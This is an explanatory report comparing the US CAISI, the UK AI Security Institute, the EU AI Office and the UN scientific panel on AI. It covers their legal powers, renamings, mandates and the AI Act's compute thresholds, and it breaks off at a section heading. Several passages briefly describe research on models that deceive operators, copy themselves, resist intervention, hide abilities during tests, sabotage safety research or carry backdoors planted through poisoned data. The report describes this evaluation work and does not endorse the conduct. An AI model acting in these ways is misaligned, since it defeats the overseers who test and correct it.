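# CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the UN scientific panel on AI: what each may do and how they relate

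## The four bodies and their powers

Between 2023 and 2026 governments set up several public bodies to test, regulate or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Four of them come up often in discussions of who checks the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI since autumn 2026) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work as a research organisation inside the British government. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies behind the most versatile models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to report each year on the state of the evidence.

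Only the AI Office can compel a company to act, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The other three work by agreement or by publishing what they find, so a company breaks no law by turning down CAISI or UK AISI.

### Models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose that label within months if a competitor releases a stronger one. The AI Act instead uses the term general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. A modest model that translates, summarises and writes passable code may well qualify without being a frontier model. The Act imposes extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models because of systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm they could cause.

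A developer (in EU law, a provider) builds a model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a hospital buys an assistant for drafting discharge letters, which a software firm built on a model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, then the hospital is the deployer. The software firm is the developer of the assistant and OpenAI is the developer of the model, so "the developer" can mean two different companies in a single purchase. CAISI and UK AISI deal mostly with model developers such as OpenAI, as does the AI Office when it supervises general-purpose models, so the hospital may never hear from any of them.

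### Testing, standards, enforcement and assessment

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where one American agency does several of these jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. For AI, governments have divided the work among separate bodies, and a company's obligations depend on which kind of work it is dealing with.

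Testing means running a model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. A test before public release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. It normally needs the developer's help, since nobody else has a copy of the model yet. The AI Security Institute lists this early access as one benefit of working with AI companies. The Institute also tests models after release.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The exercise had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them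 from assisting an attack. The result therefore reflects what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. UK AISI still considers it a minimum estimate of their abilities, because the models did original security research of a kind its staff had not seen before. OpenAI had no legal duty to take part or to change anything in response to the result.

A tester needs no permission in one common case, when the developer has published a model's trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI then assessed the model, according to the list of CAISI publications kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre.

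Standards are agreed technical practices for tasks such as running tests, securing systems and keeping records. Most of the standards that matter for AI in the United States are voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to follow them. CAISI works with other NIST staff to help industry develop these standards, and it also issues its own guidance. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "SI" is the US government's current term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help, for instance in planning a cyberattack. Developers may comment on the draft, adopt its practices or ignore it.

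Voluntary practices can still have legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter makes this point in *What's In A Name?* (2026) about safety commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Customers can write such commitments into contracts and procurement terms, and the commitments may affect what counts as reasonable care in a dispute. In the hospital example, the hospital's contract could require the software firm to follow a particular CAISI guideline. The hospital, not CAISI, would then enforce that contractual duty.

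The EU has a stronger instrument, the harmonised standard. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but a company that does not follow one must show by other means that it meets the legal requirement. This is usually slower and less certain, so most companies have a good reason to follow the standard. Providers of general-purpose models can instead rely on a 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

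The provider of one of the most advanced AI models must by law notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with the powers that the European Commission sets out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can request information, request access to a model for evaluation and require measures against a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover and have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request for information or access.

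Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company has underestimated how much its new model helps amateurs break into networks. The office would normally begin with what the Commission calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff and the company's engineers review the evidence. If that fails, the office can ask for the company's test records, examine the model and order better safeguards. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The examination might resemble UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's models, down to the individual tasks, but the company would not be free to refuse it, as OpenAI is with UK AISI.

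Scientific assessment, the UN Panel's role, places the fewest demands on companies. The Panel analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN member states. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The report might include a company's published safety research, and because the Panel may consult outside experts, it might informally contact the company's scientists. Companies don't have to file anything or meet any deadlines. If the report leads to new obligations, they will come from governments.

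### The bodies compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Body | Parent institution | Legal basis | Main function | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | Decision of the Secretary of Commerce, June 2025 | Testing models and helping industry to write voluntary standards | No |
| UK AISI | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own; it is part of the department | Testing models and researching remedies | No |
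| AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2026 for those rules |
| UN Panel | United Nations | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Assessing scientific evidence | No |

A body's legal basis affects how durable it is as well as how strong. A minister who creates an institute by decision can rename it or give it new priorities by another decision, as has happened to both national institutes. The EU would have to amend a law to take away the AI Office's powers.

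UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it cannot order a company to hand over files. CAISI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

The "no" against CAISI applies only to CAISI, and American companies remain subject to general law. Arnold & Porter think the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misleads investors by departing from its public safety commitments. But developers do not need any federal body's approval to release a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order ruled out mandatory licensing of that kind, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development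 pause and superintelligence ban*. Two bills of September 2026 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with power to enforce safety requirements, but neither has become law.

### The names, and what "SI" means

Both national institutes began as AI safety institutes and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

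The American centre's next change of name was unrelated to its tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By the next day NIST had retitled its topic page on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and by 12 October the new name appeared in press reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

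In recent US documents, "SI" means AI. The full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows that Section 3 of the order ties the new term to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that definition as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would seem to include an email spam filter.

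This is likely to cause confusion, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean something much narrower, a so far hypothetical system that surpasses humans in most fields of thought. Five days before Trump signed the order, Representative Greg Casar introduced a House bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines in roughly that way. A federal report on "SI" from the same autumn may be about software for sorting forms, whereas Casar's bill is aimed at machines that could overpower humanity.

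Old and new terms will both be in use for some time, because agencies need not change regulations, contracts or other documents they had already issued. CAISI's web page has the new name at the top and, further down, an assessment from the summer under the old one. The order applies to the executive branch and puts no duty on private companies, although Arnold & Porter advise companies to choose their words carefully when writing to a federal agency.

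The meaning of "SI" could still change, though only Congress can enact a new statutory definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one, which could be wider or narrower than the present definition. The 60 days ended in late November 2026, and Trump did not require him to publish the proposal.

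## 2023–2025: the American and British institutes turn from safety to security

The British and American governments announced their institutes within days of each other in 2023. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the Prime Minister had announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October and that the government would publish its functions on 2 November. The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The US Department of Commerce announced an American institute during the summit, which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended.

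Nineteen months later, neither institute had "safety" in its name. Judging how much their work also changed requires knowing what the founders wanted.

### The founding aims

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023 with initial funding of £100 million. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the launch as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on safety testing that political leaders and AI companies had agreed at Bletchley.

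The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The paper argued that the state should do the testing because companies followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify their results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments hold.

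The government named four subjects for the early evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities are skills that help an attacker as readily as an honest user, for instance in hacking, chemistry or biology.
- Societal impacts included manipulation, psychological harm, effects on democracy, biased outputs and discrimination.
- System safety and security meant trying to break a model's safeguards.
- Loss of control meant finding out whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

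The same paper said the institute would not be a regulator, would never certify a system as safe and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

In this document, "security" meant only protecting AI systems themselves from theft, disruption and other attacks, while "safety" covered every kind of harm from AI, accidental or deliberate, to one person or to a whole country. Both were in scope. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they used "security" to mean protecting the country from weapons, cyberattacks and crime that AI makes easier.

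The American institute had a similar purpose, but its work was closer to the traditional role of NIST, which has developed measurements and standards for more than a century. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) tied the institute to an executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed earlier that week. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content so that people could tell where a picture or text came from. It would provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks and "known impacts", and work with similar institutes in allied countries. In May 2024 the department published the institute's strategy, which rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

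### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The British AI Safety Institute had an early advantage because the leading companies had already promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems. By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

The American institute secured its first access to companies' models on 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would study with the companies how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also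 planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. They still led quickly to joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the two institutes published in November and December 2024. The institutes had agreed to a partnership that April.

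The agreements continued under the new administration, but on new terms. When Commerce announced agreements with more companies in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two original deals "have been renegotiated". The new terms reflect Lutnick's directives to CAISI and President Trump's AI Action Plan. That plan appeared on 23 July 2025, so the companies probably agreed the new terms in the second half of that year or early in 2026.

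### Britain changes the name, February 2025

By then, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government in Britain. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, especially those with security implications, and not on "bias or freedom of speech".

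Kyle justified the exclusion in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, arguing that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with these matters elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports ways of reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. Neither seems to replace testing frontier models for bias before their release.

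It was odd to exclude freedom of speech, because the founding paper had not listed it among the subjects for evaluation, though it had listed bias and discrimination.

The British institute's programme still covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control after the change of name. In Munich Kyle said the researchers "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and called the loss of oversight of advanced systems potentially catastrophic. He repeated in the letter to Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

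The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. He said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. In 2023 the government had promised to make the institute's work available to the world. The institute has since published some such results, including a July 2026 comparison of the cyber capabilities of Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models.

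### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

After returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had been the American institute's political foundation. In June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

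Lutnick gave no example to support his complaint, and it is hard to believe as a description of what the institute had been doing. The institute he was renaming had no power to regulate anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it access to their models. The complaint is more useful as a signal of what the administration wanted from CAISI, which Lutnick then spelled out in six functions that do not include the word "safety". NIST still lists them on the centre's page, with "SI" in place of "AI" and few other changes.

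#### Guidelines and voluntary standards

CAISI may write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards. A bank could use such a guideline to check whether a stranger can trick its customer-service assistant into revealing account details. Lutnick left out the standards for authenticating AI-generated content that the 2023 institute was supposed to develop.

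#### Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations

CAISI handles agreements with developers, such as the two from 2024, and with other organisations that test models. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The words "such as" allow other subjects, but "demonstrable" limits which ones. In mid-2025 most of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratory experiments, so a cautious official could have read the phrase as excluding that risk. This function does not cover classified evaluations. It also excludes biased outputs and psychological harm, unless somebody can show that they threaten national security. Lutnick did not require CAISI to publish its findings.

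#### American and adversary systems

CAISI must also assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition". This mandate is broad enough to let the centre study how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, and how many American firms have started using Chinese models because they are cheap.

Such work is closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing, since a model's rank among its competitors does not determine how dangerous it is. The wording barely covers models from friendly countries; a French model would fall under it only as a foreign system that people adopt.

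#### Backdoors and foreign influence

CAISI may search adversaries' systems for security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence", and backdoors or other covert behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request mentions a certain government agency, and then insert a flaw that an intruder can use.

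Someone could also plant a backdoor in an American model by inserting poisoned text into its training data. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute reported, from research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that this may be easier than people had believed. To investigate a backdoor in an American model, CAISI would have to rely on its more general work on AI security. If it found one in a Chinese model, it could warn users but could not take the model off the market.

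#### Coordination with other agencies

Lutnick said CAISI would develop and carry out evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. These are the agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. He did not name any that deal with health, employment or civil rights, though his list is not exhaustive.

Coordination gives CAISI no authority over its partners and no right to be consulted on their important decisions. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as only peripherally involved in that decision, even though the centre is part of the department that formally made it.

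#### American interests abroad

Lutnick's final item has no counterpart in the 2023 announcement. CAISI is to represent US interests internationally, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Its staff may therefore argue in a standards committee against a requirement that European officials want.

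The earlier promise to work with allied institutes is missing, but nothing prohibits such work, and in July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The harder problem is that CAISI now both compares American products with foreign ones and defends American producers abroad. Its measurements may still be accurate, but a foreign government choosing between an American and a Chinese model would have good reason to seek a second opinion.

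### The seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan

The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, the centre says the plan gave it "seventeen taskings". *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy kept by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, names CAISI in seventeen recommended actions. One is repeated word for word, so there are sixteen different tasks.

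| Subject | Actions | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 5 | Lead tests of frontier models for national security risks; lead the search for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' models; examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points; keep national security evaluations up to date (listed twice) |
| Helping others to evaluate | 2 | Publish guidance for federal agencies; host meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year |
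| Research | 2 | Join a Defense Department programme on understanding and controlling AI; help to organise a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses |
| Protecting companies and data centres | 2 | Help developers to guard against hackers and disloyal insiders; contribute to standards for high-security data centres |
| Attacks and failures | 3 | Support a new centre for sharing threat information; help to include AI in incident-response standards; advise agencies' security officers |
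| Intelligence | 2 | Help to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects; advise on an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies |
| Staff | 1 | Recruit leading AI researchers, as other agencies are also to do |

The total of seventeen actions overstates CAISI's power. CAISI clearly leads four of them: testing frontier models, looking for weaknesses in adversaries' models, examining Chinese models for censorship, and holding the meetings. It shares the lead with the Defense and Homeland Security departments in helping developers protect themselves. For most of the rest, it is one of several contributors or an office that others should consult. Only the meetings, which are to be held twice a year, have a timetable.

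The plan is nevertheless broader than Lutnick's six functions in one respect, because the Defense Department programme covers interpretability (working out why a model gives a particular answer) and methods for keeping AI systems under control. Safety researchers have worked on both for years, but the plan's argument for them is that military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

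Kyle had told British scientists that deciding what counts as bias was not their job, but in the United States it became part of CAISI's job for foreign models only. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. CAISI, however, was given the task of checking whether Chinese models repeat their government's views, and by December 2025 it listed "measuring foreign political bias" among its projects.

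### Mandates without a statute

As FedScoop noted in 2026, CAISI "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". That June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the ceiling Congress had set for 2026. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, put the figure at $100 million a year for three years. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, and a committee vote is an early step towards a law.

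This bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre to another agency within the department or make it an agency of its own (House Science Committee, 2026).

The British institute likewise began with a ministerial announcement and a policy paper. Ministers promised to fund it each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Official web pages differ on which department it belongs to. The AI Security Institute describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its page on GOV.UK, the government's central website, places it in the Cabinet Office. Ministers could move it between the two without an Act of Parliament.

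So far neither government has closed its institute, despite this weak legal footing. Both institutes outlasted the governments that founded them, and MeriTalk notes that CAISI survived the handover from Biden to Trump with a new name and mission. But the lack of a statute let both governments change their institutes' work quickly. Kyle removed a subject from the British institute's research in a speech, and Lutnick replaced the American institute's mandate through a press release.

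### How much of the work changed

Kyle insisted in the February 2025 press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair since 2023, said the focus had been on security from the start. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* instead presented the announcement as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would leave innovation largely free of regulation. The article described the institute as giving up work on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime.

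Computing was wrong to suggest that the AI Security Institute had stopped working on the risks of AI, as a rough check of the institute's dated blog posts shows. In May 2024 the institute reported on tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, of safeguards, and of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its posts still covered all of these subjects after the renaming, and posts on loss of control became, if anything, more frequent. In spring 2025 the institute introduced a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for whether models can copy themselves. Later posts deal with models that hide their abilities during tests or might sabotage safety research.

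Much of the societal work also survived. The institute published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* in December 2025, and it has examined whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter their users. It has also published posts about fraud and child sexual abuse material, subjects that fit the remit of its new criminal misuse team.

Bias is the clear exception. The founding paper promised to evaluate it, but no title or summary on the list mentions it as a subject of study, either before or after February 2025. That partly supports Kyle, since the institute seems to have stopped something it had hardly begun to publish on. But a blog list can miss tests that the staff described only inside a longer report or never published. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed action against crime but was "deeply concerned" that the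 government had explicitly excluded bias, and he feared that a range of harms it had promised to address would now go unexamined. His objection was about future work, and the list shows no sign of later work on bias in frontier models that would answer it.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objected to the military connection. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own vulnerabilities could endanger national security. The government had described a narrower task, assessing what the models can do in dual-use science. Nothing on the public list looks like preparation for military use, but a government would tend to leave military work off such a list, so the list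 can't settle the dispute.

A similar comparison is harder for the United States, because the 2023 announcement and the 2024 agreements referred to "safety risks" without listing subjects in detail. Some of the work has clearly continued. According to NIST, leading companies still voluntarily submit their most capable models before release, and CAISI tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It also checks models for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The centre also planned studies outside national security, on how much AI raises workers' productivity.

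The American mandate changed more than the British one. It no longer included standards for authenticating content or the commitment to study known impacts. It now covered comparisons with adversaries, the search for foreign influence and the defence of American companies against foreign regulation. British research on how models escape human control could have continued under the new name with little interruption. Lutnick's six functions for the American institute did not mention the subject, and it returned only in July, when the Action Plan brought AI control back as a problem for the Defense Department.

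## 2024–2025: the EU AI Office, the AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

While the British and American institutes were negotiating access to models, the EU was passing the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission created the AI Office before the Act passed.

### An office inside the Commission

The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the European Commission set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) explains that the Commission acted quickly because preparations for the new law had to start as soon as possible.

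The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, and works under that department's annual plan. It has no separate legal existence. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, says that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. If the office orders a company to withdraw a model, the order is legally the Commission's.

Parliament proposed an office to centralise the application of all the Act's rules, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. Negotiators reduced the proposal to a part of the Commission with its own budget line.

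A smaller office within the Commission had practical advantages over an independent agency, which would have needed founding legislation. The Commission could open the office by its own decision, move in officials from elsewhere in DG CONNECT and pay for the work from an existing programme. The Commission also already enforced EU law on large online platforms, some of which belong to companies that build AI models.

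The disadvantage is that the office is less independent than an agency would be. Its founding decision gives it the tasks of enforcing the Act and speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI to make Europe more competitive. A commissioner who wants more AI investment in Europe may be reluctant to fine a company that invests there. Starting with redeployed staff may also have left the office short of people. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls it significantly underresourced and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

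The office's main tasks are to develop ways of testing general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches and prepare the Commission's decisions. It also drafts guidelines and requests for standards, and acts as secretariat to the AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists, separate from the UN Panel, can formally alert the office to dangerous models.

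National authorities still supervise many AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. But the AI Office monitors a system when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore suggest a numerical test based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text description.

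This is a rule of thumb, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller model might qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes its provider. The Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The software firm in the hospital example could train OpenAI's model further on discharge letters and stay far below that threshold.

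### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, its online copy of the provision, sets out four duties:

- The provider keeps technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hands it over if the AI Office asks.
- It gives firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations.
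- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect a rights holder's refusal to let companies mine a work for data.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

Only the last duty requires providers to publish anything. The Commission released the template for it on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers then had nine days before the duty applied.

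Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and certain other information and do not charge for the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models classed as having systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights does not reduce that risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

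Article 55 adds four more duties for the most capable models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers and buildings that house it, against attack.

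The European Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if the model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. In its view, a model's life begins with the main training run, so risk assessment should start long before the model is released to customers.

The company must do this testing itself or pay someone to do it. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the Act does not require the office to test each new model first.

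For the first year, the duties were legally binding but the Commission could not penalise providers for ignoring them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which date applies to each of their models and to document their reasoning.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

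Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure those capabilities directly before training has finished, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This threshold is a hundred times the one the Commission uses for an ordinary general-purpose model.

Engineers usually estimate the figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. They use six because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the error.

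Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 80% above the threshold. A model with the same number of parameters would cross it at about 8.3 trillion tokens.

The same rule reproduces one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 threshold.

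The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a provider has to include later rounds of training and the compute it spent generating private artificial training data. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, all 100 count. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only informed its researchers. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. In the example above, the true figure could be as low as 1.26 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

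In distillation, a company trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the compute that went into the large model does not count towards the small one's total. A distilled model may therefore be much more capable than its compute total suggests.

Compute is a rough proxy. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

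### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run begins. The provider of the example model would report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it arrived at the number, possibly months before the model existed.

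The provider may argue in the same notification that the model should not have the label. It must then submit test results or forecasts showing that the model will not be among the most advanced. It cannot base its argument on safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to be safe still poses the risk, and the provider must continue to manage it.

The example provider might have a decent case. The threshold is fixed, but "the most advanced models" keep improving, so a model at 1.8 × 10^25 could be well behind the leaders by the time it comes out. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold as well as the model's actual or expected scores. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

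If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider, but it can reopen the matter if the facts change.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, *Annex 13*, lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and compute. The office could therefore reach a powerful distilled model below the threshold. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting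 trade secrets.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

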